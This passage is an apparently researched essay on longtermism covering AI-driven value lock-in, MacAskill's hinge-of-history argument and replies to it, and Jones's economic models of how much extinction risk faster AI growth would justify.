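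The economist Robin Hanson doubts that AI would have stable values. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), he points out that firms, cities and nations can in principle live forever, yet their values often change greatly. Software doesn't age either, but it still becomes outdated and stops working properly. These examples show that immortality doesn't guarantee stable values. They are weaker evidence against the scheme in *AGI and Lock-in*, because it would let an institution wake its founders and ask whether it has gone astray. No institution has ever been able to do this, so there is also no evidence that the scheme would work.

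### Immortal rulers and designed citizens

People might also hold on to power themselves if they no longer died of old age. MacAskill imagines Stalin copying his mind onto computers in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with the copies. Medicine that ended ageing could have a similar but milder effect.

Values could also persist if people design their successors to hold them. Most new minds after AGI will probably be AIs, and their makers will choose what the AIs value. With enough biological knowledge, parents might choose their children's values too. A dictator could then make citizens sincerely approve of the regime, and would not need secret police. Even without a dictator, a generation that passed on its moral views perfectly would also pass on its moral mistakes. People might also fix their own values. For example, a believer could remove their own capacity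 for doubt, perhaps under pressure from neighbours who had already done so.

These technologies matter only if somebody wants to use them that way, and history suggests that somebody will. Between 1209 and 1229, Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, killed about 200,000 of them, and by 1350 the sect had disappeared from Europe. The example also shows that destroying a set of values permanently is easier than preserving one. The Cathars never came back, but the Church that had suppressed them lost its hold on western Europe in the Reformation two centuries later.

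Finnveden and colleagues suggest that if AI compressed centuries of wars and power struggles into one lifetime, leaders of any ideology might need a far more stable order just to survive. MacAskill and Moorhouse discuss tools that would help leaders build one, such as lie detection and AI that always stays loyal.

Leaders could secure permanent power in stages. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, describes a world government that can hold power for 10 years, uses that time to secure the next 20, and uses those to secure another 40. He calls this lock-in escape velocity. Whether it works depends on how the risk of losing power changes. If the risk stays at 10 percent per period, the leaders have a 35 percent chance of lasting ten periods, or about 10,000 years, and will eventually lose power. If the risk starts at 10 percent and halves with every period, they have an 81 percent chance of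 staying in power forever. MacAskill's general condition is that the yearly risk must fall faster than 1/*t*, where *t* is the time since the start. A constant risk per period narrowly fails this condition, because when periods double in length, the yearly risk falls only about as fast as 1/*t*.

Karnofsky argues that a society is more likely to end up locked in as time passes, because it can choose lock-in at any point but may never be able to reverse it. If the chance of lock-in were 0.1 percent a year, it would add up to 63 percent over a thousand years, but only about 7 percent by 2100. Lock-in would then be likely eventually, but this century would have no special importance unless AI greatly raised the yearly chance. Karnofsky adds that digital people might think much faster than humans, so a great deal of history could take place before 2100.

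### Competition

Technology seems least likely to remove conflict between societies. Hanson considers a decentralised world of competing immortals easy to imagine, and sees little reason to expect that one power will take over. Karnofsky accepts that competition might keep the world changing, and gives three reasons why it might not:

- The first country to develop PASTA, even by a few months, might gain the equivalent of several centuries' lead in technology and dominate the rest.
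- The great powers might see this coming and agree to divide up the galaxy.
- Settlements in space might be much easier to defend than to attack.

MacAskill thinks star systems are probably easy to defend, though he isn't confident. An attacking fleet would have to travel for years, and the defenders would probably see it coming. They could also surround their system with dust, because a ship that hit even a speck of it near the speed of light would set off an enormous explosion. If defense is that easy, the first division of the stars could last indefinitely, whether the owners got there first, bought their stars at auction or received them under a treaty. That division could happen early, since the Sun gives off enough energy in minutes or hours to send small probes to every star in the Milky Way. But MacAskill doesn't think secure borders alone amount to lock-in, because people could still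 trade, give away territory or persuade each other.

Endless competition might also have a predictable result. If beings can copy themselves and attack each other, the hardest-working and most aggressive may end up with most of the galaxy. Karnofsky thinks this is part of Hanson's view of the future. Competition would then keep individual societies unstable but still determine what most of them were like.

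Hanson also points out that any ruler of Earth will probably meet expanding alien civilisations in roughly a billion years, so lock-in probably wouldn't last literally forever. But values that lasted a billion years would still meet MacAskill's conditions for almost any practical purpose. Hanson's more troubling objection is to MacAskill's remedy, which is to build institutions strong enough to limit competition and give humanity time to reflect on its values. Hanson replies that such central powers could cause lock-in themselves, and guesses that values would converge much faster under them than under open competition. The philosopher Eric Schliesser complains in *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) that MacAskill treats technology as the cause of lock-in and neglects the institutions that keep a culture diverse. He thinks good institutions can preserve many competing values without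 permanent war. If he is right, the same AI could produce lock-in under one constitution and lasting diversity under another, and the choice of institutions during the transition would matter even more.

### Extinction and AI takeover

Extinction is the clearest case of a lasting effect, because it persists without anyone maintaining it. Some longtermists expect the effects of everything else to fade over time. MacAskill replies that extinction may have more effect on who occupies this part of the universe than on whether anyone does.

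If humans died out but most other mammals survived, MacAskill thinks it more likely than not that another species would develop a technological civilisation in the hundreds of millions of years that remain. If none did, he gives about even odds that aliens would eventually settle this region. Treating both chances as one half, the probability that nobody replaces humanity is

0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

If the replacements would be as good as humanity's descendants in expectation, preventing extinction is worth 75 percent less to the long-term future than it first appears. MacAskill offers this figure only as an illustration. If the replacements were half as good, the reduction would be 37.5 percent. If they were more than a third better, human extinction would count as an improvement in the long run, which most people would find absurd. None of this reduces the loss to the people who would die.

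AI takeover is different because an AI civilisation would probably keep growing and might keep aliens out. People who call it a long-run disaster must therefore judge that AI would run the future worse than humans would. Most people will probably make that judgement, but MacAskill argues that they then can't consistently dismiss all other comparisons between possible civilisations as hopeless, such as one between a world led by the United States and one led by China. A critic could answer that any two human futures would be far more like each other than like a future controlled by AI. MacAskill accepts that this may be true, but thinks human futures could still differ enormously in value.

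### Lasting effects from weaker AI

Some of these mechanisms would work with less capable AI. Finnveden and his co-authors think that AI well below human level in some areas might be enough to support even an extremely stable institution, though their argument doesn't depend on this. Reistad, in a 2026 comment on the EA Forum, goes further, arguing that stable totalitarianism needs only mass surveillance, autonomous weapons and automated internal security. All three require weaker AI than a takeover by superintelligence would.

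Today's chatbots may already have a small effect of this kind. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) describes a loop in which AI models learn beliefs from people and pass them back. In its mathematical model, a population can become confident of something false if people trust the AI too much. Its data from real conversations show that users' ideas became less diverse after the release of some new AI models, which only partly supports the hypothesis. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) models a society whose AI follows values written by its developer. In that simulated society, the developer's values keep pulling subcultures towards a common centre, even when people have little influence on each other.

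| Mechanism | AI it needs | What could still end it |
|---|---|---|
| Institution run by AI | AGI or close to it | Unnoticed drift, aliens |
| Rulers who copy themselves, designed citizens | AGI and the technology it brings | Rival powers |
| Permanent division of the stars | Very rapid growth and travel between stars | Trade, gifts, persuasion |
| Surveillance and automated security | Weaker than AGI | Foreign rivals, splits among the rulers |
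| Influence of AI on beliefs and norms | Today's models | New models, new generations, competitors |
| Catastrophe that kills everyone | Possibly weaker than AGI | Nothing, though others might replace humanity |

Apart from extinction, the effects of weaker AI are likely to last for decades or centuries. They would last much longer if they persisted until somebody built AGI. Karnofsky makes a similar point about norms in *Transformative AI issues (not just misalignment)*. A society that protects animals well today might keep doing so through a technological explosion, while one that doesn't might remain indifferent to them as it expands into space. MacAskill gives the example of the American founders, whose liberal values have survived in recognisable form for more than 250 years. If the United States wins the race to superintelligence and builds those values into AI-run institutions, the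 founders will have shaped the long-term future even though they had no AI.

Bad outcomes could last in the same way. In comments on the EA Forum, Shulman describes a war with Russia that destroys NATO countries' economies and leaves China to dominate AGI development. Shulman thinks this would make permanent totalitarianism considerably more likely. The war would be over in a few years, but AGI would make its result permanent. So someone who expects only ordinary AI for the next thirty years could still think those years matter for the very long run, if they expect AGI soon enough afterwards.

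### A third of the uncertainty

MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future to fall by about a third by 2100, mostly because of events other than extinction or AI disempowering humanity.

Variance measures uncertainty as the average squared distance from the mean. Suppose the future will be worth either 0 or 100, with even odds. The mean is 50 and each outcome is 50 away from it, so the variance is 50² = 2,500. A fall of a third would bring it to about 1,670. This would happen if a well-informed person in 2100 could put the chance of the good outcome at either 79 or 21 percent, depending on how the century had gone. The average fall would also be a third if the century had a one-in-three chance of settling the outcome and otherwise left the odds even. Most of the uncertainty would remain, but a third is a very large share for one century if civilisation may last for millions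 of years.

MacAskill's figure is a judgement rather than the result of a model, and he says he isn't confident that the events behind it will happen. His reasons for the figure include a Metaculus forecast of a 77 percent chance of AGI by 2045 and 90 percent by 2100, and his own view that explosive growth is more likely than not to follow. Someone who agrees with Hanson about competition and drifting values should choose a much smaller number.

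A fall in variance also doesn't show that anyone's choices caused it. If people discovered that all societies end up with the same values regardless of where they start, uncertainty about the future would drop sharply, but not because of any decision made this century.

### If nothing can last

Karnofsky considers lock-in one of the two weakest points in his series, but he thinks part of his argument holds without it. Suppose PASTA arrives this century and digital people or AI systems replace humans as the main force in the world, but billions of years of unpredictable change follow. In his view, this would still be the most important century for humanity, which is the weaker of his two senses of "most important century", but not for all intelligent life in the galaxy. He also thinks most of the practical message would survive, because people would still be neglecting a very large change.

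He adds that a permanently open future might be an achievement of this century. If the alternatives were governments that fix their values forever and competition that fills the galaxy with the most aggressive competitors, preventing both could be the most important thing anyone ever does. That claim holds if the openness lasts once established. If people in every later century have to defend it again, those centuries share this one's importance.

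## Whether we could be living at the most influential time

If AI settles the long-run future this century, people alive today hold an extraordinary position among everyone who will ever live. MacAskill has argued that this is itself a reason for doubt. In a 2020 paper, he tests the hinge of history claim, that people alive now are among the most influential of the astronomical number of people who will ever live. He defines influence as the expected good a person can do by spending resources directly. To make the claim exact, he suggests reading "among the most influential" as "among the million most influential".

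### The base-rate argument

The argument starts from the self-sampling assumption, which Bostrom named. Under this assumption, a person who knows nothing about her own position should reason as if she were picked at random from everyone who ever lives. For example, a Scot who knows nothing about her sense of humour should put her chance of being among the 100 funniest people in Scotland at 100 in 5.4 million. Similarly, she should put her chance of being among the million most influential people ever at a million divided by the number of people who will ever live.

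The number of people still to come could be enormous. The Earth will remain habitable for roughly a billion years, long enough for ten thousand trillion people at only a billion per century. If people also settled one in a thousand of the Milky Way's stars, the total would reach a trillion trillion, or 10^24. The chance of being among the million most influential people would then be 1 in 10^18, about the same as dealing three royal flushes in a row. MacAskill's argument doesn't need such extreme figures, since the chance is still 1 in 100 million with only a hundred trillion people to come.

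A low prior doesn't always justify disbelief. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards has a prior of about 1 in 10^68, yet someone who sees the cards laid out in that order should believe it. But if the cards came up in perfect order, suit by suit, the natural conclusion would be that nobody had shuffled them. MacAskill thinks the hinge of history claim is "fishy" in the same way, because people who conclude that their own generation is pivotal are more likely to have reasoned badly than to be right.

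He gives some reasons to suspect this. Current events are easier to see than those of the past or future, so they look more important. More than two thousand years ago, the Chinese statesman Li Si urged his ruler to unify China in "the one moment in ten thousand ages". Li Si had a point, since imperial rule lasted on and off until 1912. People who want more action against extinction, including MacAskill, also have a motive to believe the risk is high. In an earlier version of the argument, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (MacAskill 2019), he adds that people have often exaggerated the dangers of new technologies, such as trains and bicycles.

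The last premise is that the evidence is too weak to overcome the prior. The strength of evidence is its Bayes factor, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Multiplying the odds before the evidence by the Bayes factor gives the odds after it. To go from a probability of 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10, the odds have to rise from about 1 to 100 million to 1 to 9. That takes a Bayes factor of about 11 million, which MacAskill rounds to 10 million. (A footnote in the paper mistakenly defines the Bayes factor as the odds after the evidence, but his calculation uses the standard meaning.)

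For comparison, a randomised trial that just reaches the usual threshold of statistical significance has a Bayes factor of about 3, and on one common scale 100 counts as decisive. The arguments for a time of perils or for lock-in by superintelligence were informal, and few outside critics had examined them closely. MacAskill saw no reason to give them millions of times the weight of a good trial.

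The 2019 version also estimates the Bayes factor directly. If this is the hinge of history, people today would almost certainly see apparent evidence of it. But people might have seen similar evidence during the Reformation, the birth of Islam or the world wars. If just one of the last hundred centuries would have looked pivotal to those living in it, the chance of seeing such evidence in an ordinary century is about 1 percent, and the Bayes factor is at most 100. A factor of 100 would raise a prior of 1 in 100,000 to only about 1 in 1,000. After considering general arguments, such as today's unusually fast growth, MacAskill put his own probability between 0.1 and 1 percent, a range he called "very made-up and very unstable".

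One response is to claim only that the present is enormously influential, even if some later time is more so. MacAskill answers that a donor should then try to send money to the later time. Another response is that nobody can send money a million years ahead, so only the next thousand years or so count in the comparison. This raises the prior a good deal, but only to 1 in 100,000 if 100 billion people live in those thousand years.

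### Mogensen on uncertain survival

Mogensen objects that MacAskill's version of the claim assumes a vast future, whereas Parfit considered the present decisive because humanity might not have one. If people knew MacAskill's version was true, they would know that humanity would survive, and preventing extinction this century would not be urgent.

Mogensen therefore assumes only that the *expected* number of future people is astronomical, which allows for a real chance of extinction. It is tempting to get the prior by dividing 1 by this expected number, but that is a mistake. Let *N* be the number of people who are alive now or will live later, in millions. If *N* were known to be *n*, the self-sampling assumption would give a 1/*n* chance of being in the top million. Because nobody knows *N*, the prior is the average of these chances, weighted by how likely each value is:

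Pr(top million) = Σ (1/*n*) × Pr(*N* = *n*) = E(1/*N*).

This can be very different from 1/E(*N*). Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the present 7.7 billion people are the last, so that *N* is 7,700, and a 90 percent chance of a trillion trillion people, so that *N* is 10^18. The expected value of *N* is then about 9 × 10^17, and 1 divided by it is about 1 in 10^18. But the average of 1/*N* is at least

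0.1 × 1/7,700 = 1/77,000.

The short future accounts for almost all of the average of 1/*N*, even though it adds almost nothing to the average of *N*. With this prior, a Bayes factor of roughly 8,500 would raise the probability to 1 in 10.

That is still 85 times the level that counts as decisive. More importantly, nearly all of this prior comes from the possibility that humanity is about to die out. If the present generation is the last, a million of its 7.7 billion members must be in the top million, so being one of them is no great coincidence. If a trillion trillion people are still to come, the chance of being one of them remains 1 in 10^18. MacAskill can use this to restate his challenge, much as he did in a 2020 correction to the 2019 post. People who believe in the time of perils or in lock-in usually think that humanity has a fair chance of a vast future, and that the present will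 have been pivotal if that future comes about. The prior for a vast future and a pivotal present together is tiny, whatever the risk of extinction.

So Mogensen's reply defends the claim that the present is dangerous better than the claim that the present shapes an enormous future. He also considers whether MacAskill could strengthen the argument by including past people. At least 100 billion people have lived, and counting them alone makes the prior at most 1 in 100,000. But nobody can send resources to the past, and MacAskill thinks people today have more influence than anyone before them.

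### Whether early people are special

In a comment on MacAskill's post, Toby Ord rejects the uniform prior. He argues that the chance of being the most influential century should be lower for centuries further in the future, because some pivotal events can happen only once. For example, if humanity goes extinct in 2090, no pivotal event can happen to it in 2500.

Ord illustrates this with Laplace's rule of succession. Suppose each century has the same unknown chance *h* of a pivotal event, and every value of *h* from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Averaged over *h*, the chance that *n* centuries pass without the event is 1/(*n* + 1), and the chance that *n* + 1 centuries do is 1/(*n* + 2). After *n* centuries without the event, the chance that the next also passes without it is the ratio of these, (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), so the chance that the event happens in the next century is 1/(*n* + 2).

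*Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries, so the chance for this century is about 1 in 2,000. Ord slightly prefers a version that gives more weight to very low and very high values of *h*, which halves the chance. He also thinks it is better to measure history in people than in years. He estimates that about a twentieth of everyone who has ever lived is alive now, so the coming century counts as about a twentieth of history. That makes the chance 5 percent, or 2.5 percent in the version he prefers. A Bayes factor of 2 to 4 would raise these chances to about 10 percent.

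MacAskill has several objections. If the first person who ever lived had used this rule, she would have given herself a 50 percent chance of being the strongest person ever, even if she knew that billions would follow. The answer also depends on whether one starts counting from the first mammals, the first humans or the Industrial Revolution. And the chances don't always add up to 1. If there will only ever be three people, the rule gives a total chance that one of them is the most influential of

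1/2 + (1/2 × 1/3) + (1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4) = 3/4,

although one of them has to be. Ord concedes a further problem, which is that the rule makes it very likely that the pivotal event has already happened. Measured in centuries, the chance of getting this far without it was only about 1 in 2,001.

Ord replies that he wouldn't use the rule for qualities like strength when the number of people is known. He means it for events such as extinction or permanent lock-in, which prevent later ones. His main point is that the prior should fall over time. MacAskill accepts that early people are more likely to be influential, but treats this as evidence to weigh after setting the prior. Ord also thinks the uniform prior implies too much about extinction risk. Extinction in the next century would make this century a strong candidate for the most influential, so a prior that nearly rules out this century being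 the most influential must also nearly rule out extinction in the next century. But counting possible future people can't show that a pandemic won't kill everyone, especially if the count assumes that humanity survives.

The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris thinks the real coincidence is that we live so early. If a trillion trillion people will ever live, the chance of being among the first 100 billion is 1 in 10 trillion, and anyone who believes in such a future has already accepted that coincidence. If the most influential million people all live in that early group, the chance that a given member of the group is one of them is 1 in 100,000. So earliness accounts for 13 of the 18 factors of ten in MacAskill's prior. Someone who can't accept the coincidence has reason to doubt that the future will be so large, or that they live near its beginning, but no particular reason to doubt that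 early people are influential.

Shlegeris adds that the argument also counts against saving, which MacAskill recommends. If money can grow for centuries, people who live early can do far more good by investing than almost anyone born later. They would then be in an exceptional position, even if this doesn't count as influence under MacAskill's definition.

MacAskill considered whether we only seem to live early in history because we are in a simulation. People in the far future might often simulate pivotal periods, so seeming to live in one could be evidence of being simulated. He is reluctant to conclude this, because a more ordinary explanation is that the arguments for our living in a pivotal period are weak. Shulman replies that being in a simulation would make little difference to what people should do. Suppose people in the real pivotal period could affect 10^60 lives, and they had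 10^50 simulated copies who could affect only their own lives. Nearly all the good these people could do would still come from the real ones.

Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, accepts that his claim about this century needs strong evidence, but thinks the century's early date makes that need much easier to meet. If there is a 10 percent chance that a stable galaxy-wide civilisation will begin within the next 10,000 years, the chance that it begins in any given century of that period is on average 1 in 1,000. His own estimate of 15 to 30 percent is still at least a hundred times higher.

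| Basis for the prior | Prior | Bayes factor needed to reach 10 percent |
|---|---|---|
| MacAskill, a trillion trillion people | 1 in 10^18 | About 10^17 |
| MacAskill, a hundred trillion people | 1 in 100 million | 11 million |
| Next thousand years, 100 billion people | 1 in 100,000 | 11,000 |
| Mogensen, 10 percent chance that this generation is the last | At least 1 in 77,000 | At most about 8,500 |
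| Ord, counting centuries | 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 4,000 | 220 to 440 |
| Karnofsky | 1 in 1,000 | 110 |
| Ord, counting people | 2.5 to 5 percent | 2 to 4 |

The rows aren't strictly comparable, because Ord and Karnofsky consider a whole century while MacAskill and Mogensen consider one person, but the choice of prior can still matter more than any evidence about AI. The lowest priors are hard to defend because they don't account for the well-known fact that people built the first electronic computers and spacecraft within the past hundred years. Ord's highest figure is also hard to defend, since the same rule would have made many earlier periods likely candidates. With a prior near Karnofsky's, we would still need strong evidence, but no stronger than people routinely get about other surprising things.

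### Whether influence grows with knowledge

MacAskill's second argument, which doesn't depend on a prior, is that people have become more influential as they have learned more and will probably keep learning, so later people should be even more influential.

MacAskill compares the present with 1600, when educated Europeans believed that witches could summon storms and that piles of straw produced mice. They couldn't have known how long humanity might last or how to protect it. They also accepted slavery and torture, so they might have spent a fortune on making the world worse. Even in 1970, nobody had worked out that a nuclear war could cause a nuclear winter, and philosophers had hardly begun to study the value of future generations. People today probably have gaps in their knowledge that are just as serious. They don't know how well civilisation would recover from a collapse, for example,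 or how to weigh a tiny chance of an enormous benefit. He doesn't conclude that people should save forever, because learning will eventually slow down and every delay leaves less of the future to improve.

Shulman doubts that influence has grown in recent decades. By the 1960s, Alan Turing, John von Neumann and I. J. Good had discussed the possibility of very powerful AI, and people already feared engineered plagues. An altruist in 1960 could have helped to found whole fields of research, which does far more good per person than making an existing field 1 percent larger. Shulman therefore thinks 1960 may have been a much better time than today to work directly on reducing these risks. MacAskill had claimed that earlier altruists couldn't have known about the risks. He replied that this claim was too strong and "probably just wrong", but he wasn't sure that he would have picked out AI in the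 1950s. He noted that one group of idealistic futurists in the late 1980s concentrated on nanotechnology.

Mogensen finds the argument at odds with MacAskill's own prior. MacAskill gives little evidence that influence rose steadily from one early period to the next. He mainly argues that people today have more influence than anyone before them, the kind of claim the self-sampling assumption makes improbable. Any growth in influence is also surprising, because earlier people can affect later ones but not the reverse. Influence can grow only because MacAskill's definition counts direct spending alone, so the trend doesn't show that saving is better.

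The trend could also stop abruptly. The writer C. S. Lewis imagined "one dominant age" that gains the power to make its descendants whatever it pleases. People would become more influential as that age approached, and those who came after it would have little influence, however much they knew. If AI brings such an age in the 2040s, a donor could accept everything MacAskill says about learning and still have only about twenty years to save. It would make sense to train researchers until then, but not to set up a fund for the year 2300.

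### A prior about people and evidence about a technology

MacAskill applies the argument to Bostrom and Yudkowsky's story about AI, in which the first superintelligence determines everything that happens afterwards. If it arrives soon and people can affect what it does, those people are the most influential who will ever live. Someone who accepts the story can't fall back on the weaker claim that the present is merely very influential, because in the story no later time could be more influential. MacAskill concludes that anyone who can't believe the hinge of history claim has to reject this story too.

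The logic is valid, because a story can't be more probable than something it implies. Someone who gives the hinge of history claim a probability of 0.1 percent therefore can't give the story more than that. But by the same logic, someone who finds strong evidence for the story must raise the probability of the claim. Which estimate should change depends on which has better support.

A prior based on the number of future people is poor grounds for a forecast about a machine. Some generation had to be the first to control a nuclear chain reaction. Before Fermi's reactor ran in 1942, a sceptic could have called it an astonishing coincidence for that to be their own generation, but this was no reason to distrust the instruments once the neutron counts were rising. Ord compares MacAskill's use of the prior to Bostrom's example of the presumptuous philosopher, who tells physicists that they needn't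 run an experiment because counting observers has already shown which theory is right.

A better prior for AI would be based on the history of the technology. Karnofsky describes an Open Philanthropy report with forecasts based only on how long people had been trying to build AGI, how much effort they had put in, and the fact that they hadn't succeeded by 2021. Its best guesses were an 8 percent chance of AGI by 2036, 13 percent by 2060 and 20 percent by 2100. These figures leave out how AI works and how fast it is improving, yet they are far higher than 1 in 100 million.

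MacAskill's scepticism has more force against other parts of the story. In his reply to Ord, he listed three claims that he found extraordinary:

- Almost everything about the fate of the universe gets decided at one point in time.
- That point is basically now.
- Almost nobody else has noticed.

Evidence about AI bears mainly on the second claim. It is little help in judging whether the results would last for billions of years, or whether anyone can tell today which actions would improve them. Nobody has measurements like Fermi's for those questions, and people have a poor record of judging the long-run importance of events. The third claim becomes less true as more people take AI seriously, but that also reduces how much good one more person can do, as Shulman points out.

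### MacAskill's change of view

In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill said he now took seriously the idea that human-level AI could arrive within three to five years, followed by an intelligence explosion. He had moved his research to preparing for AGI.

The first is the track record of two styles of reasoning. People who take the *outside view* expect broad trends to continue and treat the present as typical. People who take the *inside view* look at how a particular process works, even if it implies that the broad trends will break. In early 2020, for example, anyone who took the exponential growth of coronavirus cases seriously could see that ordinary life was about to change. MacAskill had informally compared the two styles since 2017, and he thought certain people who used the inside view had been right about the pandemic, the timing of vaccines, solar power and progress in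 AI. Some had bet money on their predictions and earned much higher returns than the market.

This weakens his argument that people who think they live at a pivotal time have probably reasoned badly. But he kept no formal score, which he regretted, and bold predictions that came true are easy to remember. He also admitted that superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, don't share many of his new views.

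His second reason is that the evidence about AI had become much better. By 2025, AI models were doing well on tests of machine-learning research, and researchers had measured how fast computing power and algorithmic efficiency were growing. His third is that investment in AI is going from a tiny share of the economy to a large one, which can happen only once, so these five to ten years should bring more progress towards AGI than other decades. This is a specific reason to think the period is unusual, which MacAskill had said was missing.

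He also changed his mind about whether early work can make a difference. In 2012 and 2013 he attended seminars on Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and found them frustrating because he thought such speculative work would have little impact. He now thinks it has been enormously influential. That influence is evidence that a few people can shape how others think about AI, but it is not yet evidence that they have made the outcome better.

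MacAskill didn't give a new probability for the hinge of history claim. His 2019 range was 0.1 to 1 percent, and reaching 10 percent would take a Bayes factor of 11 from the top of that range or 111 from the bottom. AI progress since then could plausibly justify a factor of 11. A factor of 111 is more doubtful, because much of that progress would also have happened if AI's effect were going to be large but either impossible to steer or temporary.

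### Long chains of plausible steps

Some sceptics are more troubled by the number of steps in the argument than by the prior. For AI to make these decades uniquely influential, it must become extremely capable and change the world enormously. The change must also last, other outcomes must be possible, and somebody must be able to tell in advance which is better. *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* replies to a blogger who multiplied the probabilities of a series of steps to argue that AI is unlikely to cause a disaster. It calculates that five steps at 90 percent each give 59 percent overall, and at 80 percent each about one in three. At 50 percent each, they give only 3 percent. The terms may also change meaning between steps. For instance, evidence about AI that writes software may have little bearing on AI that could run a mine or a police force.

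Yudkowsky, in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, replies that people can make almost anything look improbable by dividing it into enough steps. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave each a 50 percent chance, which put the chance of winning at about 2 percent. After Trump had passed four of them, Silver's method would have given 25 percent for the other two, but prediction markets gave 74 percent. Yudkowsky finds three common errors in such calculations:

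- People estimate each step without assuming that the earlier ones have happened. A candidate who has won the early contests is stronger than he looked at the start.
- They overlook other routes to the same result.
- They avoid probabilities near 100 percent, so every extra step lowers the answer.

These are errors in using the method, which is itself sound. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post quotes a former participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, who recalled that its top forecasters used the method all the time. Assuming that the earlier steps have happened doesn't always make the later ones more likely. If AI has already compressed a century of progress into a decade, lock-in becomes more likely, but people may have less chance of steering what happens. Someone who gives the first four steps 90 percent each and the last one 20 percent ends up with 13 percent, and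 more confidence in the technology can't raise that above 20 percent.

The people who check the steps also aren't a random group. Those who find the argument convincing may spend years improving it, while those who find it absurd work on something else. Suppose five sceptics each reject a different step and accept the other four. Believers can then truthfully say that four of the five disagree with each objection, although all five reject the conclusion. A record of successful predictions helps because it doesn't depend on who has spent longer on the argument. Forecasters can build such a record for AI capabilities within a few years, but nobody can build one for claims about what will last a million years.

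## What AI could mean for people alive in these decades

People can doubt every claim about what will last a million years and still care how AI affects those who live through its arrival. For those living through it, a larger effect from AI isn't always much better, because extra wealth usually matters less the richer someone is.

### What extra consumption is worth

Economists describe this with a utility function, which assigns a number to how well off a person is at each level of consumption. Let *c* be consumption as a multiple of today's level, and suppose utility is −1/*c*. A rise from 1 to 10 adds 0.9, a rise from 10 to 100 adds 0.09, and all growth beyond 100 adds at most 0.01. If utility is instead the logarithm of *c*, the rise from 10 to 100 adds as much as the rise from 1 to 10, and utility has no upper limit.

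The number γ in the interest-rate formula, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value, is 1 for logarithmic utility and 2 for −1/*c*. With a γ of 2, even ordinary growth eventually brings most of the possible benefit. At 2 percent a year, consumption rises 2.7-fold in fifty years, which is worth 0.63 out of a possible 1. A sevenfold rise, the equivalent of a century of ordinary growth, is worth 0.86. The main benefit of reaching that level in ten years would be that people got there sooner.

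People's decisions about saving and insurance give some evidence about the right value of γ, so choosing it is partly an empirical question. But nobody has ever chosen between 10 and 100 times today's average consumption, and AI might create goods that no amount of money can buy now. When the gains go to different people, choosing γ is also an ethical question, because it requires judging how much a gain to a billionaire matters compared with a gain to a cleaner.

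### Growth at the risk of extinction

Charles Jones, who expects weak links to delay fast growth, has also asked how much danger such growth would justify. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023) starts with a model in which each year of running advanced AI raises consumption by 10 percent and carries a 1 percent chance of killing everyone. Society can stop running the AI at any time and keep the gains.

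Standard American estimates put the value of a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times average yearly consumption. A 1 percent chance of death is therefore as bad as losing 6 percent of consumption in every future year. Running AI for a year adds 10 percent to consumption, so it is worth that risk at first. As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more relative to consumption. They should stop running AI once a year of life is worth ten times their yearly consumption, because the 1 percent risk then cancels out the 10 percent gain.

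With logarithmic utility, that point comes only after 40 years, when consumption has risen 55-fold and the total chance of extinction has reached one in three. With a γ of 2, it comes after four and a half years, with consumption up 57 percent and a total risk of 4 percent. But if the risk is 2 percent a year, it costs 12 percent of consumption from the start, and society shouldn't run the AI at all, even with logarithmic utility. Jones calls both risk figures "completely made up". The model mainly shows how much the result depends on γ and on a risk that nobody can measure.

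It also helps explain why people might disagree about AI even if they agreed on the facts. With a γ of 2, an average American should accept a risk of up to 1.7 percent for one year of this growth. Someone who consumes half as much should accept up to 4 percent, because they have more to gain from extra consumption and, in the model, less to lose by dying.

Jones's other model is a single gamble in which AI either kills everyone immediately or permanently raises growth from 2 to 10 percent a year. He also considers an extreme case in which consumption becomes infinite at once, and a medical benefit that halves the yearly death rate from 1 to 0.5 percent, doubling life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The table gives the highest risk of extinction worth accepting in each case.

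| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

The risk that infinite consumption would justify is surprisingly low when γ is 2 or 3. If γ is 2 and a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption, an average American already has a utility of 6 out of a maximum of 7. With later years discounted, ordinary growth would provide about half of the remaining gain anyway. The other half justifies a risk of only about 7 percent.

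Longer life changes the answer because its value doesn't shrink as people get richer. With Jones's numbers and growth left at 2 percent, his formula shows that halving the death rate would by itself justify a risk of about 26 percent. Unless γ is close to 1, AI's effect on medicine therefore matters far more to people alive today than its effect on economic growth. Jones's calculation includes people born later, but it gives the same result for one person who each year has a 1 percent chance of dying and discounts the future by another 1 percent.

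Giving more weight to later years can raise or lower the acceptable risk. With a γ of 2 and infinite consumption, Jones finds that it falls from 7 to 3 percent if AI doesn't lengthen lives, but rises from 30 to 91 percent if it does. The 91 percent is partly due to faster population growth, because fewer people die. If the number of births stays fixed and nobody discounts the future, doubling lifespans justifies a risk of at most 50 percent.

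The same reasoning can also justify spending to reduce the risk, and *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) estimates how much. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's output per person. Jones considers a 1 percent risk within ten years, half of it preventable, where spending a full year's output would remove half of the preventable part. Under these assumptions, people should spend 15.8 percent of national income on prevention every year, even if they care only about themselves. When Jones varies the assumptions, the average recommended share is still above 8 percent, though spending nothing is best if the risk is low and prevention works badly.

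### Whether to wait for safer AI

Society could also delay AI until it is safer, an option that Jones's 2023 paper leaves out. Houlden's *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* (2024) adds this option to Jones's model and, after a later correction to the results, shows that a pause is best in some cases.

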